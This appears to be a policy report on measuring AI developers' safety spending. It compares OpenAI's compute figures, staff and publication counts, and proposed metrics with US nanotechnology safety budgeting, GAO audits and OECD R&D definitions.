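Chen's figure may also include the monitoring overhead, since Altman named monitoring as one use of the compute. In the example with 80,000 chips, the monitors alone use 4,000, which equals the low end of Chen's range. If Chen's figure does include monitoring, safety research might have gained nothing, and adding the two figures together would count monitoring twice.

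OpenAI has published more precise figures on a different question. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after 7 August, OpenAI's allocation of GPUs, the chips that run its models, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other classes. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed and total GPU allocation to those workloads fell by about 2%.

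However, model class is a poor guide to a workload's purpose, since "Astra-class" covers both an alignment experiment on Astra and a training run to improve Astra's coding. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads into its more secure environments first, so safety's share of the remaining Astra work may have risen even as the total fell. The GPU figures therefore can't confirm or contradict Chen's range. But they suggest that OpenAI can track its compute by category each week, and could produce the same chart for safety if it also labelled workloads by purpose.

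### Comparing 2023 with 2026

The two 20% figures measure different things, and Chen's range measures something else again:

| Figure | Numerator | Base | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, July 2023 | Compute for superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 | Promised amount |
| 20%, August 2026 | Compute that the monitors use | Inference compute that OpenAI monitors | Estimate as of August 2026 | Added cost |
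| 5% to 10%, September 2026 | Compute moved from training new models to safety work | Probably all of OpenAI's compute | Up to September 2026, from an unclear start | Change |

In the example, the 2023 pledge of 20% comes to 500 to 2,000 chips at a steady rate, the 2026 figure of 20% comes to 4,000, and Chen's range comes to 4,000 to 8,000. The real numbers are surely different, and newer chips do more work than older ones. Still, a company could multiply its safety compute several times and continue to report 20%, or report 20% for a much smaller effort.

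To make the figures comparable, OpenAI would have to report:

- how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, and how much it has used in each quarter since, in a unit that adjusts for different chips
- how much of each quarter's compute went to superintelligence alignment, other safety research, evaluation, security and monitoring, as separate amounts
- how it treated work that served both safety and capability
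- how much inference it monitored, and what the monitors used
- when the 5% to 10% shift began, what safety work used before and after it, and whether the later amount includes monitoring

OpenAI's more recent disclosures have focused on conduct. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* describes an OpenAI report of 18 November 2026 on new security guidelines, in which the company confirmed that it had postponed model releases and paused training. CoinGape gives no figure for the money or compute lost to these measures.

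A share offering could add some of the missing totals. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reports that OpenAI was preparing one in July 2026. A prospectus normally contains audited accounts, which could show the company's total spending on compute, but like Anthropic's, it might have no separate line for safety.

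## Estimates and metrics from outside the companies

Outsiders can't see the developers' accounts, so some have tried to estimate safety effort from public information such as staff profiles, job advertisements and research papers. Others have sent the companies a questionnaire or proposed figures that the companies could report themselves.

### Counting safety staff

By one estimate, 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026. That was at most 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column reprinted by Mint, that the companies declined to give her staff numbers. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them.

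Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Its broad definition included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and stopping them from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai also considered people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults. Bug bounty participants are often outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. But the search would miss employees whose public profiles don't mention safety, and Olson accepts that it probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

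OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many people at the company work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

The objection is reasonable, because staff time can be a joint cost just as compute can. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 work only on safety and another 200 spend a fifth of their time on it. Counting only the specialists gives 5%, adding up the hours gives the equivalent of 90 full-time people, or 9%, and counting everyone who contributes gives 25%. Only the companies know how their employees divide their time, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 373 is without the companies' numbers.

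Glass.ai's count is also a possible baseline for the staff moves that Anthropic announced in November. If the company still had about 119 safety staff, moving more than 100 people would nearly double the number. Both Glass.ai and Anthropic included security in their definitions, which makes the figures easier to compare. But the count was eight months old by then, and if it understated the total by as much as Anthropic claims, the proportional increase was much smaller.

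A narrower definition of safety staff gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers teams that work full time on technical safety research or interpretability, and lists the equivalent of 30 full-time staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai found 254 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI combined, more than five times as many. xAI's staff and a few months of hiring may explain part of the gap, but the difference in definitions probably explains much of it. For example, Glass.ai counts security engineers, while the narrower analysis does not.

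The 11,000 employees, like Anthropic's 5,300, are a poor basis for judging research effort. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while research made up 12% and 7%. Denain and Hutcheson don't separate safety from other research, and they warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

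Still, hiring on this pattern would lower safety's share of all staff even if safety kept pace with other research. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 400 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety. It then hires another 1,000 people, including 100 researchers, 10 of whom work on safety. Safety's share of all staff falls from 4% to 2.5%, but its share of researchers stays at 10%.

### Counting publications

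Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Google language model used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how likely a publication from a given date was to be about safety.

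Rounding can distort the result when titles are vague. If the model gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, Finke's method would count none of them, although by the model's estimates about four probably were.

According to Finke, people in AI safety usually rank Anthropic first for its commitment to safety, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it. Safety's share of publications, however, had fallen clearly at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI, and Finke concluded that someone judging the two by their current output might rank them equal. Google DeepMind's share was lower but rising slightly. The confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so a ranking based on these shares is weak even as a ranking of publications.

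In a cross-post of the study, Finke questions how closely publications track effort. The method gives a post on a company's front page the same weight as one of hundreds of papers in an index. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which the study missed, and Finke agreed that a new version should include it. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

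The most serious objection is that developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build more capable models. If a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects and publishes ten of each, safety makes up half of its published research but only a fifth of all its research. If it later publishes 40 of the capability projects, safety's published share drops to a fifth with no change in the work. Finke acknowledges a similar possibility at Anthropic, where the teams behind products such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal.

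The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, includes a count of safety papers rather than a share. The count covers technical research that could help avert large-scale harm and excludes model cards and papers on hallucinations. It lists 46 publications by Anthropic, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI from 2023 to May 2026.

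Anthropic's count of safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Finke found that their share of its research fell. Both results could be right if, for example, Anthropic had published 10 pieces of research in 2023 and 40 in 2025, since the safety share would then have fallen from 70% to 50%.

### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also sent the nine developers a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

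One question covered each technical safety team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff. Companies were to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic and Meta named teams, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

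OpenAI's list suggests that the figure of 15 safety staff was too low, or at least out of date by 2026, since it would mean fewer than two people for each subteam or project. The institute had offered all nine companies the same definition and counting rule, but eight still gave no number in their replies. A common definition would make headcounts easier to compare, but it doesn't give companies a reason to publish them.

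The institute asked about safety practices, testing and internal use of models, but not about safety spending or compute. The index records some grants to outsiders, such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, but these reveal little about what a company spends on its own safety work. The institute also says it can't assess what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

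### How the developers rank

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's count of safety staff, March 2026 | 119 | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 28 | 40 |
| Finke's safety share of publications, to 2025 | Falling, now close to OpenAI's | Rising | Lowest, rising slightly |

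Anthropic has the most safety papers but may not have had the most safety staff. Glass.ai counted 119 at Anthropic and an average of about 85 at the other three companies, but Olson doesn't split the total for those three, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have had more than Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had more safety staff for its size. The share of its employees working on safety was above the four-company average only if it had fewer than about 3,500 employees at the time. It had about 5,300 by the end of September, and Olson gives no figure for March.

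Google DeepMind ranks second in number of safety papers but last in the share of its publications that are about safety, because it publishes so much other research. It has more safety papers than OpenAI and, by the narrower staff count, 30 people to OpenAI's 15. Z.ai has at least ten people working on product safety but no papers in the institute's count, so a ranking by papers would wrongly suggest that it had no safety staff.

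The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether people count staff or papers, whether they include product safety and security, and whether they use totals or shares. None of these rankings is good evidence of which company spends more on safety.

### Figures the companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The figures would come from the companies' own records. Three of the metrics cover staff, compute and money, and could help to measure safety spending, though that isn't their purpose.

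| Metric | Definition | Feasibility | Main limits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers by team, and how their performance varies | Moderate to high | Performance is hard to measure, and headcount also changes with funding, the job market and strategy | Moderate to high |
| 12. Distribution of compute | Operations used for each activity, from pre-training to serving customers | Moderate to high | Companies may categorise activities differently, and efficiency gains change the amounts | High |
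| 13. Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | High | The share can rise because of larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste | Moderate |

The headcount metric is the most directly useful for safety because Chan and colleagues want it broken down by team. They exclude staff who build products on existing models, as well as business, marketing and legal staff, which avoids the problem with using all 11,000 employees as a base. Personnel departments already have the records. Most of the difficulty and much of the sensitivity come from performance data, such as salaries and progress towards research goals, which wouldn't be needed for safety reporting.

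Headcount may become a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the research. A safety team could lose half its staff yet run more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues also point out that headcount could stay high, or rise, while some essential tasks still need people.

The compute metric sorts work by stage rather than purpose, into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models and external deployment. Evaluation has its own category, but safety research could fall under experimentation, post-training or internal use. To produce a figure like Anthropic's 6%, a company would also have to sort the work in each stage by purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels jobs as they reach a computing cluster, and the same software could presumably label each job's purpose.

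They rate this metric as highly sensitive because it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many developers stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024. Percentages would reveal less than amounts but would still show a company's priorities.

The capital share contains no information about safety by itself, but it makes the other figures more useful. Suppose a company publishes safety's share of its research compute, *c*, and safety's share of its research pay, *p*. If *k* is compute's share of R&D spending, and pay makes up the rest, then:

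safety's share of R&D spending = *k* × *c* + (1 − *k*) × *p*

In the earlier example of a firm that spent 9.5% of its research budget on safety, *k* was 75%, *c* was 6% and *p* was 20%. If the capital share, *k*, were 90% and the other two values stayed the same, safety would receive only 7.4% of the budget. The calculation uses *c* as a share of cost, but Chan and colleagues measure compute in operations, so a company would first have to price those operations. Headcount by team could stand in for *p* if safety researchers earned about as much as their colleagues.

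Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They consider the compute and capital-share metrics promising candidates for this reporting, along with reports on AI's role in high-stakes decisions and on AI systems that subvert research. They don't include headcount among these candidates, and suggest that outside organisations estimate it from public sources, much as Glass.ai did.

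Industry-wide totals would keep each company's figure private, unless there were so few companies that someone could work out a company's figure from the total. Suppose three companies each use 100 units of research compute, and devote 2, 6 and 10 of them to safety. The published share would be 6%. Investors and the public couldn't identify the company at 2%, but that company would learn it was below average. The company at 6% would learn that its rivals were not doing less on average, which might weaken one reason to cut its own safety work.

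Those lessons would be wrong if the companies had counted different things. If the company at 10% included security and the others didn't, the 6% would be an average of figures that aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues warn that adding up or comparing metrics without standard measurements could mislead, because companies may define tasks differently. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might have reasons to skew it. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the results, or collect some of the data for the companies under standard rules.

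## The US nanotechnology programme: shared categories over separate agency budgets

US federal agencies have reported their nanotechnology research under common headings for more than 20 years while keeping separate budgets. For years, one heading covered only safety research. Auditors and outside critics checked what the agencies put under it, so there is good evidence of how a shared safety category works in practice.

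Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where familiar materials can behave in new ways. Some nanoparticles are small enough to enter human cells, so agencies that develop the technology also study its risks. In 2001 the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate the work. According to *Nanotechnology* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Initiative has no research money and cannot tell agencies what to study.

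### How the cross-agency budget works

A law of December 2003 directs the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, to set "program component areas", the headings under which agencies report. A subcommittee of representatives from the participating agencies writes the definitions. Each year the agencies sort their nanotechnology research spending under the headings and report the amounts to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. They may count each dollar only once. The council then publishes the figures in a supplement to the President's budget.

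The most recent edition is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The table shows what some of the agencies spent in fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars. Safety research now falls under "responsible development".

| Agency | All nanotechnology | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 764.9 | 19.1 | 2.5% |
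| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 0 | 0% |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 453.0 | 13.5 | 3.0% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 52.8 | 2.8 | 5.3% |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 100% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 100% |
| All agencies, including others | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 2.4% |

Common headings have not made these budgets more alike. The share reported under the safety heading ranges from none of an agency's nanotechnology budget to all of it, because the agencies have different jobs. NIOSH studies hazards to workers, while the Department of Energy aims to improve energy technology. NIH has one of the lower shares, yet it spends more under the heading than NIOSH and the EPA combined.

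Each agency settles its spending with OMB, the White House science office and Congress, but no one manages nanotechnology spending as a single budget. Some environmental and industry groups wanted the Initiative to have its own money and the power to move safety funds between agencies. Agency officials mostly preferred the existing arrangement, and GAO thought central control would be hard to combine with the way the government funds research.

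### How the headings changed

From 2001 to 2004 the agencies sorted their work into nine "grand challenges", including the use of nanotechnology to improve the environment. Seven program component areas replaced them in fiscal 2005. The seventh, "societal dimensions", grouped environmental, health and safety research with education and with research on ethical and legal questions. As concern about the risks grew, the agencies agreed to report safety research separately within that area, and in December 2007 it became its own program component area.

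By the 2026 supplement, the council had reduced the list to five headings: foundational research; applications, devices and systems; research infrastructure; education and workforce; and responsible development. The council's 2011 plan treated safety research as only one part of responsible development, so the current heading is probably broader than the old one.

NASA's figures now include nanotechnology work in its science division that it did not report in earlier years, which makes total federal spending look larger without any new research.

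### The 2008 audit

For fiscal 2006 the council reported $37.7 million of safety research, about 3% of the $1.3 billion that agencies spent on nanotechnology. GAO examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research. Those agencies accounted for 96% of the reported safety money.

GAO applied the council's definition, which counted a project as safety research if its "primary purpose" was to understand and address nanotechnology's risks to health or the environment. Members of the audit team read project abstracts and grant applications independently of one another. When they doubted a project's classification, they discussed it with the agency and changed their assessment if the agency could support its classification.

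The auditors decided that 22 of the 119 projects did not belong under the heading. These accounted for $6.5 million of the $37 million examined, or about 18%. NSF had funded 20 of them, for $6.4 million, and NIOSH the other two. The auditors found no errors in the projects reported by the EPA, NIH and NIST. Correcting the figures would lower the safety share of NSF's nanotechnology budget from 6% to about 4% and leave most other agencies' shares unchanged.

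Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to solve another environmental or safety problem. NSF had funded research on better water filters and on cleaning up contaminated soil, and NIOSH had funded work on sensors that detect toxic gases in workplaces. This research could protect people, but its main purpose was not to find out whether nanomaterials are dangerous.

GAO mainly blamed the reporting categories. Many of the 22 projects had begun under the grand challenges, when environmental improvement had its own category. The projects continued after that category was dropped in 2005, and programme managers told GAO that they had reported them under safety because no other category fitted better. The effect was the same as relabelling, although GAO did not accuse anyone of trying to inflate the total.

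GAO also found that the agencies had no guidance on dividing a project's cost between headings. NSF was the only one of the five that divided costs this way. It funded 16 large research centres that worked on many subjects, and reported part of their cost as safety research.

The safety total had a gap in coverage because the Food and Drug Administration had no research budget. It left out 15 projects that the agency had funded from its operating money between 2004 and 2007, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH left out its work on nanotechnology for delivering drugs, which also produced information about toxicity, but this was correct because safety wasn't the work's main purpose. A primary-purpose test will always miss useful by-products of this kind.

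GAO recommended that the White House science office work with OMB and the Initiative's coordination office to give agencies better guidance on reporting research that is primarily about safety.

### A much lower estimate

In the same month that GAO released its audit, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies put federal spending on safety research for 2006 at only $13 million in a press release, *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*. The Project was part of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington. Its chief science adviser, Maynard (2008), explained how the Project reached that figure in his testimony to a House committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*.

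The Project began with 246 projects that the government had listed in a strategy for safety research. It read the published abstracts, looked up budgets in public sources and sorted the projects into four groups:

- **Highly relevant:** research specifically about nanotechnology's effects on health, safety or the environment, including projects where most of the work was about this.
- **Substantially relevant:** research on applications or basic science that had a substantial and explicit bearing on risk.
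- **Some relevance:** for example, drug research that also produced useful data on hazards.
- **Marginal relevance:** for example, new microscope techniques that someone might also try out on risk questions.

Only 62 projects were highly relevant, and they cost an estimated $12.8 million. Including the substantially relevant projects raised the total to $28.9 million. In its strategy, the government had reported $68 million for the whole list. Maynard accepted that every project on the list had some relevance to safety, but he called the $68 million "highly misleading" because the government hadn't stated how relevant each project was or how much each one cost.

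Maynard's top group and GAO's test look similar on paper, since both ask whether a project is mainly about risk. But GAO accepted $30.5 million, more than twice as much. The projects in Maynard's annex, added up by agency, show where the two counts part:

| Agency | Agency's own count | Passed GAO's test | Maynard's "highly relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 10 projects, $3.6m | 10 projects, $3.6m | 10 projects, $1.3m |
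| NIH | 18 projects, $5.6m | 18 projects, $5.6m | 12 projects, $1.8m (6 without amounts) |
| NIOSH | 23 projects, $4.3m | 21 projects, $4.2m | 21 projects, $4.9m |
| NIST | 2 projects, $2.4m | 2 projects, $2.4m | 4 projects, no amounts |
| NSF | 66 projects, $21.1m | 46 projects, $14.7m | 12 projects, $1.6m |

The last column is approximate. The annex includes some projects without funding in 2006, and its amounts for all agencies add up to about $11 million, less than Maynard's own total.

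Most of the gap comes from NSF, mainly because Maynard defined "highly relevant" so strictly. He excluded general instrument development and exploratory biology that was not directly about risk, and NSF funds a lot of basic research. He also put large programmes with a significant safety component in the second group. If a centre spent $10 million a year, $2 million of it on safety, NSF would report $2 million. Maynard's narrow total would include none of the centre's budget, and his wider total would include all $10 million.

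Timing probably explains the gap at the EPA, where both counts found ten projects but Maynard's amount was about a third of GAO's. GAO used obligations, the money an agency commits in a given year, while Maynard estimated annual funding. A three-year grant of $400,000 would count as $400,000 under GAO's method and about $133,000 under Maynard's. Most of the EPA projects in the annex are listed at close to $133,000. Missing amounts may account for some of the difference at NIH and NIST.

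Maynard's wider total of $28.9 million is close to GAO's $30.5 million partly by coincidence. The wider total includes NIH projects on tumour imaging and drug delivery, a kind of work that NIH did not report as safety research, so two organisations can publish similar totals after counting quite different projects.

The choice of project list also affected the Project's headline claim about Europe. Using the same test, the Project estimated that European countries had spent nearly $24 million on highly relevant research. The US figure was $20.4 million when the Project used its own broader inventory, which included American projects missing from the government's list. This removed most of the difference from Europe, though a broader search might have raised the European figure too.

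### The guidance stayed the same

John Marburger, who ran the White House science office, generally agreed with GAO's findings but saw little need for its proposed remedy. In his reply to the audit, he wrote that people could reasonably disagree about how to classify basic research, that agencies already had extensive guidance, and that the government relied on its programme managers' judgement. He also doubted that small reporting differences harmed coordination. He promised only to discuss the matter with the agencies.

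GAO later closed its recommendation as "not implemented" because the science office and the coordination office had issued no new guidance. In a second audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), GAO reviewed projects that seven agencies had reported as safety research for 2010. For 18% of them, it was unclear whether the work was primarily about risk. GAO again named the lack of detailed guidance as a cause and added that agencies had not always reported comparable data.

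Marburger had a point about coordination. Agency staff met regularly and knew one another's projects, so they didn't need an exact total to avoid duplicating work. People outside government had only the published figures:

| Fiscal year | Heading | Reported amount | Share of nanotechnology funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Safety research, within societal dimensions | $37.7m | 3% |
| 2010 | Environment, health and safety | About $90m | About 5% |
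| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9m | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | Responsible development | $49.1m | 2.3% |
| 2026, proposed | Responsible development | $15.5m | 1.1% |

The rise between 2006 and 2010 is too large for misfiled projects alone to explain, unless the error rate grew enormously. The fall between 2010 and 2024 is harder to interpret, because the heading changed and agencies may have moved work elsewhere.

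The President's 2026 request would cut total nanotechnology funding by 32% from 2025 and funding for responsible development by 68%. NIOSH, which expected to spend $8 million in 2025, would have no nanotechnology budget. Because responsible development still has its own heading, readers can see a cut that the totals alone would hide.

### What companies could copy

AI developers could copy the basic arrangement by writing the definitions together, with each developer then reporting its own spending under them. Comparisons between developers might even be more useful than comparisons between agencies, because Anthropic and OpenAI do much more similar work than the EPA and the Department of Energy do.

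Developers would also need a heading for work that resembles safety research but has another purpose. Using a model to find security holes in hospital software, for example, is similar to NSF's research on water filters. The work may protect the public, but it does not reduce the risks of the model itself. Without a separate heading, a developer will probably report some of this work as safety spending. The same could happen to existing projects whenever the companies revised their categories, unless they also agreed where to move those projects.

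The agencies' experience also supports checking individual projects. OMB analysts looked at the totals for each heading and could not tell from them that a filter project was under the wrong heading. GAO found the errors by reading what each project was for. An auditor at an AI company would have to do the same with research plans and a sample of computing jobs.

Companies have no equivalent of OMB, which can require every agency to report each year as part of the budget process. When the Future of Life Institute asked nine AI developers for the size of their safety teams, only one gave a number. OMB also helps decide how much money the agencies get, and rival companies would be unlikely to give that power to whoever collects their figures.

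Agencies don't compete for customers either, so they can publish the titles, abstracts and often the costs of their projects. This allowed Maynard to re-sort the projects by his own rules. If an AI developer published a similar list, rivals could learn what it planned to build. Outsiders would probably have to rely on an auditor who saw the list in confidence.

Competition also gives companies a stronger motive than agencies to relabel spending, since they can advertise their safety record to customers and investors. NSF misclassified 30% of its safety money even though it had no product to sell, so unaudited company figures could easily be less accurate.

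Companies may also worry that common figures will lead to demands for a minimum level of safety spending. In 2008 Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money for safety, and a draft House bill contained the same minimum. Under such a rule, an agency could have moved closer to its target by continuing to count a water-filter project as safety research.

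## National research statistics and the relabelling of costs

Companies also report their research spending under shared definitions, even though, unlike the nanotechnology agencies, they compete with each other. Statistical offices around the world ask firms what they spend on research and development (R&D), using definitions from a manual by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The manual defines what firms may count as R&D but does not set how much of it they do. The OECD published the first edition in 1963, a year after experts agreed on a common approach in the Italian town of Frascati, and the current edition dates from 2015.

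### Five tests and three types

In the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), R&D means creative and systematic work that aims to increase the stock of knowledge or to find new applications for it. An activity must pass all five of these tests:

| Test | What it requires of a business |
|---|---|
| Novel | The work aims at findings that are new to the firm and not already in use in its industry |
| Creative | It starts from original ideas that aren't obvious, which rules out routine changes |
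| Uncertain | Nobody can tell at the outset exactly what will result, or how much time and money it will take |
| Systematic | The firm plans and budgets for the work and keeps records of it |
| Transferable or reproducible | The firm records the results so that other researchers could use or repeat them |

Failed research can pass, and so can secret research, as long as the firm's own researchers could build on the records.

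Much safety research would easily pass the novelty test, but the test excludes some useful work. A developer that copies a safeguard its rivals already use may considerably reduce the risk from its models and still have no R&D to report. That makes sense for statisticians who want to measure new knowledge, but measuring safety effort would require another heading for adopting known safeguards.

The three types of R&D differ in the expected use of the results. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, and produces additional knowledge as it does so. In one of the OECD's examples, modelling how a crystal absorbs radiation is basic research. Studying how temperature and impurities affect the absorption,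 to improve radiation detection, is applied research. Testing a new detector made from the crystal is experimental development.

An AI developer could divide its interpretability work into the same three types. Studying how models represent facts would be basic research, looking for a signal that separates lies from mistakes would be applied research, and building a lie detector would be experimental development. But these types don't separate safety from capability, because building a lie detector and building a faster chatbot are both experimental development. The developer would have to identify safety spending separately within each type.

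### Where research stops

An accountant would struggle to classify most real projects using only the five tests, so the manual also contains rulings on hard cases. The right-hand column below lists similar work at an AI developer. The comparisons are loose because the manual's examples are mostly machines, drugs and ordinary software.

| Activity | Ruling | Similar AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests | Excluded, even if research staff do them | Rerunning an existing test for dangerous capabilities |
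| Prototypes | Included while the main aim is further improvement | Training a trial model to see whether a safety method works |
| Pilot plants | Included until they run as normal commercial units | An experimental model that the firm later sells |
| Clinical trials, phases 1 to 3 | Included by convention | Trying out a new safeguard on a small group before release |
| Clinical trials, phase 4 (after approval) | Included only if they bring a further advance | Studying the safeguard once customers use it |
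| Troubleshooting | Usually excluded | Repairing a filter that blocks harmless requests |
| New research on problems found in production | Included | Developing a new training method after a released model misbehaves |
| Security software | New techniques included, standard methods excluded | Inventing a way to protect model weights, or encrypting them with existing tools |
| Routine compliance with regulations | Excluded | Filing a safety report that the law requires |

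Under these rulings, an activity can stop counting as R&D once researchers have answered the question behind it. Designing a new safety test counts, but running the finished test on later models does not. This division of evaluation work is workable, but it leaves much of what the public cares about outside R&D.

Including routine safety tests in safety spending distorts its share of R&D if the R&D total excludes those tests. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on R&D, including $60 million on safety research, and another $30 million on routine safety tests. If it reports the combined $90 million as 9% of R&D, a third of the numerator isn't in the denominator. The developer could report 6% of R&D and list the tests separately, or add the tests to both numerator and denominator and report about 8.7%.

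Some boundaries are vague even in the manual. The OECD concedes that it is hard to say when experimental development of an aircraft becomes routine preparation for production, and leaves the decision to "engineering judgement".

The first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers may serve research and also generate electricity or break ice, and under the manual only the additional costs that arise from its experimental nature count as R&D. For preference training, that would be the extra cost over a purely commercial version. The rule is probably easier to apply to icebreakers than to preference training, since shipyards have built many ordinary icebreakers and know what they cost.

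### Software and machine learning

Software takes up only a few pages of the 2015 edition, and it became one of the main subjects readers asked the OECD about. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a consultation draft, works through a machine learning project stage by stage. The OECD has since issued final guidance under the same title.

According to the draft, preparing data counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Building and training a model is usually experimental development at best, even if the people doing it call it research. Evaluation before release resembles a phase 3 clinical trial, and counts if the R&D depends on it and it resolves the right kind of uncertainty. The presumption against counting is strongest for monitoring and maintenance, although a project to develop a new automated monitor could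 qualify by itself. On this reading, most of the 20% that OpenAI adds to its inference compute to monitor its models would not count as R&D, but some of the engineering that produced the monitors would.

The OECD describes a useful rule from the UK tax authority for classifying tests. Tests count as research if their purpose is to feed results back into development, but not if they only confirm that the software works. For example, if evaluators find that a model gives dangerous advice and researchers use the results to develop a new way of training it, the tests count as research. The same tests don't count if evaluators run them to approve a finished model for release.

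Automation could make these rules harder to apply. The OECD warns that machine learning work may become routine as it is automated, in which case it might no longer count as R&D. The manual also treats a human contribution as essential to creativity, so every R&D project needs a researcher. A developer whose AI agents ran ten times as many experiments could in principle have less R&D to report, if the experiments had become routine. Categories for safety work would become less useful as automation increased if they depended on how much of the work people did.

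### Counting people

Statisticians count research staff both by headcount and in full-time equivalents. To calculate full-time equivalents, they divide the hours people spend on R&D by the normal hours of a full-time job, so two engineers who each spend half the year on research count as one.

The method would address Anthropic's objection to Glass.ai's count, that safety is part of all its key teams' work, but somebody has to record or estimate the hours. Job titles are little help. The OECD notes that the manual's "researcher" includes people who lead experimental development, and that software engineers are likely to be among the leading researchers in several industries. A survey that asked AI developers for "safety researchers" might therefore miss engineers who spend all their time building safeguards.

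### From questionnaire to table in the United States

The US Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, survey business R&D every year. NCSES reports that the 2023 sample was 46,000 companies out of about 1.16 million. The survey covers for-profit companies outside farming with at least ten employees in the United States. The sample always includes companies known to do large amounts of R&D, so Anthropic and OpenAI have very probably received the form.

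The law requires every company in the sample to answer, but only 71% did for 2023, so the statisticians gave those answers more weight to make up for the missing ones.

One coordinator at each company gathers answers from accountants, personnel staff and research managers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About BERD* lists the subjects of the five sections:

- the company's ownership, activities, revenue and employees
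- where its R&D takes place and how it accounts for the costs
- work that customers or grants pay for
- spending on property and equipment, including some software
- strategic and technical information about the R&D

Companies break down their R&D spending by the three types and by kind of cost, such as salaries. In odd-numbered years they also report how much goes to particular applications, including defence, energy and health.

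A question about software shows how a safety question might work. Companies give the percentage of their R&D that was for software. They include the full cost of any project with software applications, even if it has other uses, so the percentages for different technologies can add up to more than 100%. The OECD calculates that software accounted for nearly 43% of the $634 billion of US business R&D in 2021.

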